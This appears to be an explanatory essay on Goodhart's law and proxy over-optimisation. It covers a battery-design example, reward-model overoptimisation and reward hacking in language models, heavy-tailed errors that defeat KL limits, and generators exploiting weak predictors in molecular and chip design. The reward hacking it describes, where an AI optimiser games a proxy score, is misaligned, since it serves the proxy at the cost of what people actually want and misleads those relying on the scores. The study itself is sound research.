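A function with no errors in its scores can still fail if it omits something. Suppose the company has three units of engineering effort to divide among longer life, lower cost and fire safety. On a new scale, its true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra bit of effort on one aim adds less than the bit before. The best division is one unit for each aim, with a true utility of 3.

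The proxy has terms only for life and cost. A program that maximises it will take the unit away from safety and split it equally between life and cost, giving (1.5, 1.5, 0). The proxy rises from 2 to 2.45, while true utility falls from 3 to 2.45.

The same search would have helped at first if the engineers had started by putting too much effort into safety. At (0.2, 0.2, 2.6), true utility is 2.51. Moving effort from safety to life and cost raises it to 3 at the equal division, then lowers it to 2.45. The proxy rises the whole way, so the engineers couldn't tell from its value when to stop.

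With logarithms instead of square roots, the loss has no limit. True utility is 0 at the equal division, about −3.8 when safety gets 0.01 units, and about −8.4 when it gets 0.0001. The proxy never rises above 0.81.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy for true utility goes wrong. In its model, true utility increases with every attribute, limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. The proxy includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor, because otherwise the optimiser could lower one further, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise the proxy again.

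Their main theorem is that completely optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will bring utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. One set of sufficient conditions is that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, that each unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

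The square-root example meets the requirement for diminishing returns, but the loss stops at 0.55 because zero effort on safety sets a floor that isn't very low. Most real attributes probably have a floor too, since there is a limit to how much damage one battery can do. The theorem is therefore best understood to mean that the result can be as bad as the omitted attribute allows. It also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If a longer-lasting cell were automatically less likely to catch fire, searching for longer life would also improve safety.

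A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that matters only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward M on reaching its goal but then spends a long time in a state that earns nothing. Suppose the proxy also gives M/20 for each step at an intermediate stage. This error looks small, but the agent can collect the extra reward at every step, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never go on to the goal. With M = 100 and a wait of 1,000 steps between visits to the goal, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying put earns 5 per step under the proxy.

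### Searching beyond the questions

The analyst asked the manager only about lifetimes up to 15 years, and the manager's answers fit a lifetime utility of either 1.25 or 1 for a 20-year battery. Suppose a new material makes such a battery possible at $200, and the fitted function uses 1.25 when the correct figure is 1. The function then gives the battery a utility of 0.75, so a program would choose it over design B, which has a utility of 0.62, even though the battery's true utility is 0.60. The function includes lifetime and is exact over the range the analyst asked about, so the program goes wrong only because it searches past 15 years.

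The best-known experiment on this kind of failure used language models. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of responses, so that it predicts which one a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is thus a proxy utility. Measuring what happens to true utility would require an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used most of the labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

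They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To measure how far the search had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of responses before and after. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

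best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, sampling about 1,400 responses would give the highest gold reward, 1.25. Sampling 60,000 would lower the gold reward to 1.16, even though the chosen response would have a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

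Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length, even when answers become tediously long. Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because under the earlier formula the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score. But the experiment didn't rule out every other cause, and errors with a different distribution could also have contributed.

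The simulated human is a more serious limitation, because the experiment covers the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between a person's answers and what the person wants. If a manager's answers ignore fire safety, a gold model that reproduced them perfectly would ignore it too.

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only problem.

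Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They prove that, in their model, the gain in true reward from searching is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the candidates, K is the KL divergence that the search may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of candidates relevant to a given request. The K term limits what any search of that size can achieve. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates and, in the model, reveal nothing about the rest. Data becomes less useful very quickly under this formula. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

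Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold reward each proxy could reach rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues found each best stopping point by looking at the gold reward, which someone with only the proxy can't do. As of September 2026, they still listed a test with human preferences as future work. The ceiling doesn't apply directly to batteries described by two attributes, because comparing two batteries gives some information about similar ones.

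### Shrinking scores and averaging over utility functions

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst expected before the evaluation. For normal errors, the formula is the one given earlier, but m and s now describe the analyst's expectations for designs of that kind. Suppose an untried design scores 0.66, and the analyst expects such designs to be worth 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the score's error is 0.05, the fraction is about 0.26 and the adjusted score is 0.54. Design B is again the better choice, because its score is exact and stays at 0.62.

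Shrinkage addresses selection on error. If every design has the same prior and the same size of error, shrinkage corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. It improves the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for A/B tests, the randomised trials companies use to compare product changes.

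To shrink the scores, the analyst must supply the prior and the size of the errors. If the new chemistry is really worth 0.70 on average, a pessimistic prior will make the company reject good batteries. The formula also assumes normal errors. If a few records are faulty, an extremely high score should make the analyst suspect a fault, but the formula shrinks all scores by the same fraction.

An analyst who is unsure of the utility function itself can average over the candidates. If P(u) is the probability of utility function u after the person's answers, the company chooses the design x that maximises

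Σ P(u) × E[u(x)].

For the manager's colleague, whose weight on lifetime might be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, this is the same as using his average weight of 0.51, which favours B. Averaging keeps the company from relying on one lucky fit, so it mainly addresses selection on error in the function.

Averaging over candidate utility functions can also help with extrapolation, but only if the candidates include the right possibilities. For the 20-year battery, the analyst might consider both a lifetime curve that keeps rising after 15 years and one that goes flat. The new battery then has a higher average utility than B if the rising curve has a probability above 13%. The analyst has to judge whether it does, because questions about lifetimes up to 15 years can't settle this.

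The result also depends on how the analyst scales the candidate functions against each other, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. The 13% threshold comes from giving a 15-year battery at $100 a utility of 1 in both functions. Giving a 20-year battery at $100 a utility of 1 instead would change the threshold to 15%, even though the two curves stay the same.

### Planning for the worst utility function

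Preference-robust optimisation avoids putting probabilities on the candidates. The analyst collects every utility function that agrees with the person's answers, calls this set 𝒰, and chooses the design whose worst expected utility is highest:

maximise over x: the minimum over u in 𝒰 of E[u(x)].

After two error-free answers, the colleague's weight on lifetime lay between 0.429 and 0.625. Over that range, the lowest utilities are 0.38 for A, 0.43 for C, 0.54 for D and 0.63 for B, so the company should build B. With the two lifetime curves, the 20-year battery has a worst case of 0.60, so B is still the better choice, however unlikely the flat curve may be. The method therefore protects against extrapolation errors as long as 𝒰 includes functions that assign low utility outside the range covered by the questions. However, the company may give up a probable large gain to avoid an improbable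 small loss.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several attributes without assuming an additive form. Each paired comparison becomes a linear inequality that removes some functions from the set, and the program approximates the remaining functions by flat pieces. With two attributes, finding the worst function is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A more general version also handled three attributes but took a long time.

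They also assume that the person is risk-averse across attributes, which means preferring a gamble between "good life, bad cost" and "bad life, good cost" to a gamble between the best and worst batteries. The manager had the opposite preference in the test of additivity. Their set would therefore exclude her true utility function, so the worst case over that set would give no guarantee for her.

A wrong answer can also rule out the true utility function. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reports that people choosing between risky options repeat their choice about 75% to 85% of the time when asked again. If the figure is 80%, and errors are independent and equally likely on every question, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong, and twenty answers have only a 9% chance of all being right. Chen and Liu instead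 estimate the utility function and the size of the response errors together, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. This method tolerates contradictory answers but again relies on one fitted function.

### Limiting the search

The company can also keep the flawed function and search less. It might score fewer designs, or subtract a penalty for moving away from the designs that its engineers would normally produce:

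maximise E[proxy utility] − c × KL divergence,

where a larger c means a more cautious search. This mainly addresses extrapolation, because designs close to the familiar ones are more likely to lie in the range that the questions covered. It also leaves fewer chances for a lucky error. The cost is every real improvement that lies further away.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't give a higher gold reward for the same distance moved, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

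A milder form of best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always taking the top one. A smaller λ favours high-scoring candidates less strongly. Earlier theoretical work had shown that ordinary best-of-n over-optimises when n is large and the proxy's error stays fixed. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies the milder form for proxies with errors. In a constructed example, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the search to stop exactly where true reward starts to fall, which is possible because the example includes a formula for true reward.

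A KL limit can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that a program can then reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated option. Suppose such an option has a proxy score of 1,000 and normally turns up once in a billion tries. Producing it once in a thousand tries raises the average proxy score by 1 but hardly changes average true utility. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two random options.

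Capping scores prevents this, though a faulty record at the cap can still rank first. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Their reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of true utility, and they doubt that real errors are.

It is hard to decide how far to search without measuring true utility. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to reduce true utility, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. They seem right that developers can't know this when there is no independent check on the proxy. But then developers also can't know where the limit should be, and can only set it well below any point that might be dangerous.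 When developers can measure something close to true reward, as in the simulated experiments, they can use smaller searches to predict where true reward will peak.

A company can also alternate short searches with new questions. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing a reinforcement-learning search into k rounds, with new comparisons before each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can keep true utility rising by repeatedly giving the program a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and letting it move only a short way each time. This works only if the program doesn't waste resources and the person knows which attributes matter.

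### Attributes that no candidate function contains

Suppose removing the fire-resistant casing from design B saves $10, which raises its score on the manager's fitted function from 0.62 to 0.66. Every function of lifetime and cost that gives cheaper batteries higher scores also ranks B higher without the casing, so the average and the worst case over those functions do too. Shrinkage doesn't change the order either if both scores have the same prior and the same error.

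More answers about lifetime and cost would only make the company more confident in the wrong battery. Adding a random term to each score for whatever the list leaves out wouldn't fix this unless the term were different for batteries without a casing. Otherwise, it would make both scores less certain but leave the unsafe battery ahead.

Limiting the search to the engineers' drafts gives some protection without anyone having to name the attribute. But if one draft in a hundred lacks a casing, a search through 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one without a casing, and its lower price makes it more likely to be chosen. To find out that the casing matters, the company needs someone to examine more than the chosen battery's lifetime and price before the factory starts making it.

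## Evidence from automated design systems

Drug researchers already run searches like the one that led the battery company to drop the casing. Their programs generate molecules, predict each one's properties and learn to produce more like the highest scorers. Several groups have published details of how these searches go wrong, so molecular design is a good place to compare the theory with experience.

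### How the molecular design loop works

Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez (2026), in *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, use a typical version of the loop. A neural network first learns to write chemical structures as strings of characters from examples in ChEMBL, a public database of biologically active molecules. A copy of this network becomes the generator, which produces 64 molecules in each round. Chemistry software calculates the molecules' properties, and a desirability curve converts each property into a score from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal), as u₁ and u₂ did for a battery's lifetime and cost. A formula combines each molecule's scores into a reward R, but molecules too similar to earlier ones get no reward.

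The program then adjusts the generator so that its log probability of writing each molecule X moves closer to a target:

log P₀(X) + σR(X).

P₀ is the probability under the original network, and σ sets how strongly the reward counts. If σ were 10 and the generator matched the target, scoring 0.3 higher than another molecule would multiply a molecule's probability relative to the other's by about 20. The first term keeps the generator close to familiar molecules, much like the KL penalty in the theory of over-optimisation. One run lasts 3,000 rounds and produces 192,000 molecules.

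This loop uses two kinds of proxy. The property predictors stand in for laboratory measurements. The combining formula, along with the desirability curves and the list of properties, stands in for what the project team wants from the molecule as a whole. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (Van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) warns that generators can "cheat" a combined score by producing molecules that score well without meeting the project's aims, especially when the predictions are poor. To fix such a failure, the team needs to know which proxy caused it.

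### Molecules that exploit weak predictors

Docking software estimates how well a molecule fits into a pocket of the target protein. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that scores from AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, depend heavily on the size of the molecule, so a molecule generator can raise them just by adding atoms. Stricter measures of whether molecules bind specifically to their targets have not improved as fast as the docking scores. Strong binding is the right objective for a design team, so the error here is in the score used to predict it.

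Researchers keep using docking partly because it needs little computation. Van den Broek and colleagues say that accurate models of binding tend to need too much to run inside the loop. If a better simulation took an hour per molecule, scoring 192,000 molecules one after another would take about 22 years. A loop that needs so many scores therefore tends to rely on the predictors that are easiest to exploit.

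*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (Medina and Janet, 2026) estimated the size of this kind of error in a search for molecules that would block EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. A model trained on only 800 molecules guided the search by predicting activity. A second model of the same type, trained on about 36,000 molecules, served as the reference and had no influence on the search.

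Predicted activity rose strongly, but the reference score did not rise with it. The small model overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on average, and the gap widened as the search continued. The scale is logarithmic, so a molecule overestimated by 0.9 would need about eight times the predicted concentration to have the same effect. Hits were molecules with a new core structure that scored above 0.65 on every objective, and the reference model confirmed only about half of them. Judged by the reference model, the extra searching was useless but not harmful, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

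The search already accounted for the small model's uncertainty estimates by drawing many plausible activity values for each molecule, converting each into a desirability and averaging the results, as in an expected-utility calculation. This didn't prevent the overestimates, because averaging helps only if the plausible values are centred in roughly the right place, and for these unfamiliar molecules they were too high.

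Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, also searched for EGFR inhibitors, using separate predictors for activity, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. When they did not restrict the search, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules differed greatly from the predictors' training data and from known EGFR inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they may well be right. But nobody made the molecules, and a new kind of inhibitor would also look unlike the known ones, so the experiment shows that the predictions had little support without showing that they were false.

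### Keeping the search where predictions are reliable

Yoshizawa and colleagues designed the program DyRAMO to limit how far the generator can stray from each predictor's training data. It measures the similarity of two molecules by dividing the number of structural features they share by the number that at least one of them has. For each predictor, the program sets a minimum similarity between a new molecule and the most similar molecule in that predictor's training data. A molecule that falls below any of the three minimums gets a reward of zero.

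The right minimums are hard to guess because the predictors were trained on different molecules. If the minimums are strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies all three, but loose minimums give little protection. DyRAMO picks a combination of minimums, runs a whole design search under it and scores the result. The score is the average reward of the best tenth of the molecules, multiplied by a number that rises with the strictness of the minimums. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the next combination to try. Each series of trials covered only 40 of the 512,000 possible combinations.

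It settled on minimums of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes. Its grades reached about 0.38, while the grades for randomly chosen minimums never got much above 0.2. The resulting molecules had high predicted activity, and many contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors.

In a more demanding test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data and ran the search again. It produced gefitinib, a cancer drug they had removed. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that resembled molecules in more than one training set, and the search again found inhibitors among those removed, with measured activities of about 7 to 8 on the logarithmic scale. These results are better evidence than high predicted scores because chemists have measured these molecules' activity. The tests were still fairly easy, because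 the generator had learned from 224,153 ChEMBL molecules, which may well have included gefitinib, and the predictors had probably still seen close relatives of it.

The method depends on similar molecules having similar properties. Yoshizawa and colleagues note that a small structural change sometimes alters activity drastically, and a similarity limit can't detect these cases. When they used 13 properties instead of three, most of the similarity minimums had to be low. Adding objectives can therefore make each prediction less reliable, because fewer molecules are similar to the training data of every predictor.

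Medina and Janet tried two ways of using each predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty instead of a fixed limit. In the first, confidence becomes another term in the score, alongside activity and the other objectives. In the second, the score stays the same but the generator learns less from uncertain molecules. If two molecules have uncertainties of 0.5 and 1, their weights are 2 and 1. Dividing these by their average, 1.5, makes the first molecule count 1.33 times in the update and the second 0.67 times.

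The second version worked much better in the EGFR experiment. It raised the share of hits that the reference model confirmed from about 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled their number. Adding confidence to the score made little difference to either. Medina and Janet suggest that adding confidence distorts the generator's objective because confidence is not itself a goal. A confidence term also requires the team to decide how much predicted activity to give up for it, and here all the terms had equal weight.

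Medina and Janet ran two other tests, which are less informative. In one, they added random noise to a property that software could calculate exactly, with more noise for molecules further from a familiar set. The unguided generator moved away from the noisy region, and guidance improved the share of true hits only slightly. Random noise is probably easier to avoid than the errors of a trained predictor, because it doesn't consistently reward any particular structure. The other test had no reference model. They counted a hit as true if the predictor that guided the search was confident about it, so a search that favoured confident predictions was almost bound to do well.

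Both safeguards protect against bad predictions but cannot correct wrong trade-offs. A battery without its fire-resistant casing could pass a similarity limit and still outscore the safe version, even if its lifetime and cost were predicted exactly.

### Sum, product and Chebyshev scores

To study the combining formula by itself, Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez used properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure, and treated the results as the truth. (In a real project, even these would be proxies. Liu and Liu point out that the usual score for ease of synthesis only approximates how hard a molecule is to make.) With D₁, D₂ and so on for the desirability scores and weights w that add up to 1, they compared three formulas:

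sum: w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

product: D₁^w₁ × D₂^w₂ × …

Chebyshev: 1 − the largest of w₁(1 − D₁), w₂(1 − D₂), …

For two properties with equal weights, the formulas give these rewards:

| Scores on the two properties | Sum | Product | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, a perfect score on one property makes up for total failure on the other, which is impossible under the product. Under the Chebyshev formula, improving the better property doesn't improve the overall score until the worse one catches up.

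The battery manager's utility function and the product formula represent different preferences. Design C lasts 15 years but has the worst cost. The utility function gives it a utility of 0.60 and design D 0.53, so the manager prefers C. The product formula would rank D above C, because C's cost score is zero, which makes its total score zero whatever the weights.

In the first experiments, the generator had to produce molecules with particular values of two properties, ease of synthesis and the tendency to dissolve in oil rather than water. Each setting had five runs. All three formulas worked when the target was close to what the generator normally produced, or far away but broad. When the target was both narrow and far away, every run with the equally weighted sum collapsed. The reward stopped rising at about round 1,000, and the generator kept producing almost identical molecules. Its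 output had moved toward the target for the oil-and-water property but away from the target for ease of synthesis. The product and Chebyshev formulas both reached the target.

This failure came from the combining formula, but it wasn't over-optimisation. All three formulas gave their highest reward to the molecules that met both targets. With the sum, the generator got stuck on a partial success before reaching those molecules, and its reward stayed mediocre. A team could see this from the reward alone, whereas an overestimated activity looks like progress.

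Giving more weight during the search to whichever property was further from its target prevented the collapse, and so did drawing new weights at random every round. A bonus for varied output also helped, but only two of the settings tried for this target, 0.075 and 0.1, worked consistently. Changing the weights during the search means that the generator no longer follows a fixed set of trade-offs. If the weights came from somebody's answers, the team could apply the original weights when ranking the finished molecules, but only to the molecules that the search had found.

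The product formula lost much of its advantage when Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez added molecular weight as a third property. With a distant target, it progressed slowly because one poor score kept the reward low even when the other two improved. The sum got further on average, but its results varied widely from run to run and included many near-duplicates. The Chebyshev formula made almost no progress even with a nearby target. With three equal weights, it gives two thirds of the full reward to a molecule that fails completely on all three properties, and perfecting two of them adds nothing while the third still fails.

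Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez conclude that no single formula is best for every problem, and their results support this for the one type of generator they used. The results can help a team choose a formula that trains a generator well, but they can't show which formula matches the team's preferences, because the experiment didn't use anyone's preferences.

### Scores learned from chemists and from laboratory data

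Choung and colleagues came closer to eliciting a utility function in 2023 by turning medicinal chemists' paired comparisons of molecules into a score. A year earlier, Sundin and colleagues had tried to learn a chemist's goals interactively, to replace the trial and error by which chemists usually set scoring formulas. According to *Automating reward function configuration for drug design* (Urbonas, Ajileye and colleagues, 2023), the generator in that method proposes molecules, the chemist judges each with a yes or no, and the program adjusts the scoring formula to fit. The program chooses which molecules to ask about, much as preference-learning programs choose their next comparison.

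Deciding whose goals the program should learn is harder, because experts may disagree. Urbonas and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little agreement between chemists about which molecules to prioritise. Pooling their answers may hide the disagreement. Suppose one battery engineer gives lifetime a weight of 0.3 and would build design A, while another gives it 0.7 and would build design C. A single function fitted to both engineers' answers might give lifetime a weight of 0.5, which favours design B. That could be a fair compromise, but neither engineer would have chosen it.

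Urbonas and colleagues respond by leaving out the chemists' judgements. They take pairs of molecules that a laboratory has already tested and count one as preferred if it comes closer to the project's target on every test. They then use these pairs to fit a weighted sum of computer predictions that need little computing power, with a logistic rule much like the one for paired comparisons. Van den Broek and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that expert judgement is indispensable because priorities shift as new data arrive and formulas can't yet capture what experienced drug developers look for.

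The laboratory pairs can't show how much of one property to trade for another, because one molecule in every pair is at least as good as the other on every property and better on at least one. They can show which predictions deserve more weight, because the fitted score uses predictions in place of test results. The method therefore mainly compensates for errors in the predictors. Someone still has to decide what the project needs when choosing between a more active molecule and a safer one.

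Urbonas and colleagues tested their score under optimisation, but only in simulation. They used six goals from a public benchmark, each defined by a known formula, and started with 20 random molecules. In each of 20 cycles, a program fitted the score, searched for molecules that did well on it, evaluated ten of them with the true formula and added the results to its data. On average, the molecules came within 0.054 of a benchmark result from searching on the true formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough, as Urbonas and colleagues acknowledge, partly because the benchmark search started from better molecules. The result supports alternating short searches with fresh measurements. But the learned score used exactly the same components as the true formula, so the test did not cover scores that lack a relevant attribute.

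They also used records from four real drug projects. At each stage, they fitted the score to the laboratory results available and used it to rank the molecules that the project tested next. They judged the rankings against the project's own formula for combining laboratory results. The learned scores eventually matched or beat the scores that the project teams had written by hand, with rank correlations up to 0.4 higher, even though the teams' scores used newer predictors. However, the teams had already chosen which molecules to make, and no generator had searched for weaknesses in the learned score. In the Instagram engineer's comparisons, a function that did well on ordinary options did badly on near-optimal ones.

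### Checking designs in the laboratory

Most of these experiments checked one computer score against another. Medina and Janet call their reference model an "oracle", but say it is only a stronger model, not an experimental test. It had the same design as the small model and was trained on the same collection of data. If both models overrate a certain structure, the comparison will count molecules with that structure as true hits.

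Liu and Liu say that laboratory follow-up remains rare. They describe a 2019 study in which a generator designed inhibitors of DDR1, another protein. Two of them worked in cell experiments, and one of those also had favorable pharmacokinetics in mice. A second molecule-design program led to rentosertib, a drug candidate for fibrosis with published results from a mid-stage clinical trial. Both projects came from the same industrial group.

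These cases show that the loop can produce molecules that work, but not how often a high score is misleading. To estimate that, researchers would have to synthesize and test a random sample of the top-scoring molecules, including ones that chemists found unpromising, after both short and long searches. A few successes are even weaker evidence about the combining formula, because a molecule can block its target exactly as predicted and still have the wrong balance of potency, safety and cost.

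### Several metrics at once in chip design

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) proposes a similar loop for computer chips. Language models would suggest about 10,000 designs a week, and increasingly detailed checks, from simple reasoning to full simulation, would narrow these to one or two for further development. Sankaralingam accepts that the program might game a badly chosen objective, and calls multi-objective optimisation "the first defense". The program would score each design on speed, response time, power efficiency and cost together, and gaming one of these usually makes another worse.

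The argument is sound for some kinds of error. A program that optimises only for speed might keep adding memory to a chip, and a cost metric would penalise that. Similarly, a limit on molecular weight will eventually stop a program that keeps adding atoms to a molecule to improve its docking score.

Using several metrics also makes it less likely that a design is chosen because of random error, as long as the metrics' errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 designs are equally good, and each metric has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the company picks the design with the best score on one metric, that score will be too high by about 0.19 on average. If it averages four metrics with independent errors, the overestimate falls to about 0.10. But if one simulator produces all four metrics and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate is still about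 0.18.

The molecular experiments show that the defence can fail in practice. Yoshizawa and colleagues' unlimited search had to satisfy three predictors at once, but still moved to molecules unlike any in the predictors' training data. Medina and Janet's search scored molecular weight and polar surface area as well as activity, but the activity predictor was still wrong by 0.9 units. Molecules whose activity it mispredicted could still have acceptable weights.

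Chip simulators can also have a shared blind spot. Sankaralingam lists heat among the reasons real chips fall short of their simulations. Suppose a simulator leaves out heat, and the program packs the circuits closer. Shorter connections could improve speed, response time and power efficiency, and a smaller chip would cost less. All four metrics would favour the design, even if the real chip overheated and had to slow down. This is a predictor failure, and a simulator that included heat would expose it.

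An omitted attribute causes the same trouble even when every prediction is correct, as with the battery's casing. Many chips have circuits that detect and repair memory errors. These circuits take up space, use power and can add delay. If none of the four metrics measures reliability, removing the circuits can improve all four. Adding metrics helps only if at least one of them gets worse when the program exploits the others.

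Sankaralingam has not tested the defence. In his experiments, language models proposed solutions to design problems taken from published papers, and another language model judged nearly all the solutions workable. He did not run a long search on several metrics and then build the winning chip to see whether it performed as predicted.

As further protection, he proposes that chips already in use send back performance data, which the company would use to correct its simulations and objectives, and that people still decide whether to manufacture a design. The performance data would probably reveal overheating, although the first chip the system designs would have no data of its own. The data would reveal missing error protection only if the company recorded memory faults. The people approving the design could catch the problem earlier, but they would need to see which circuits the program had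 removed as well as the four scores.
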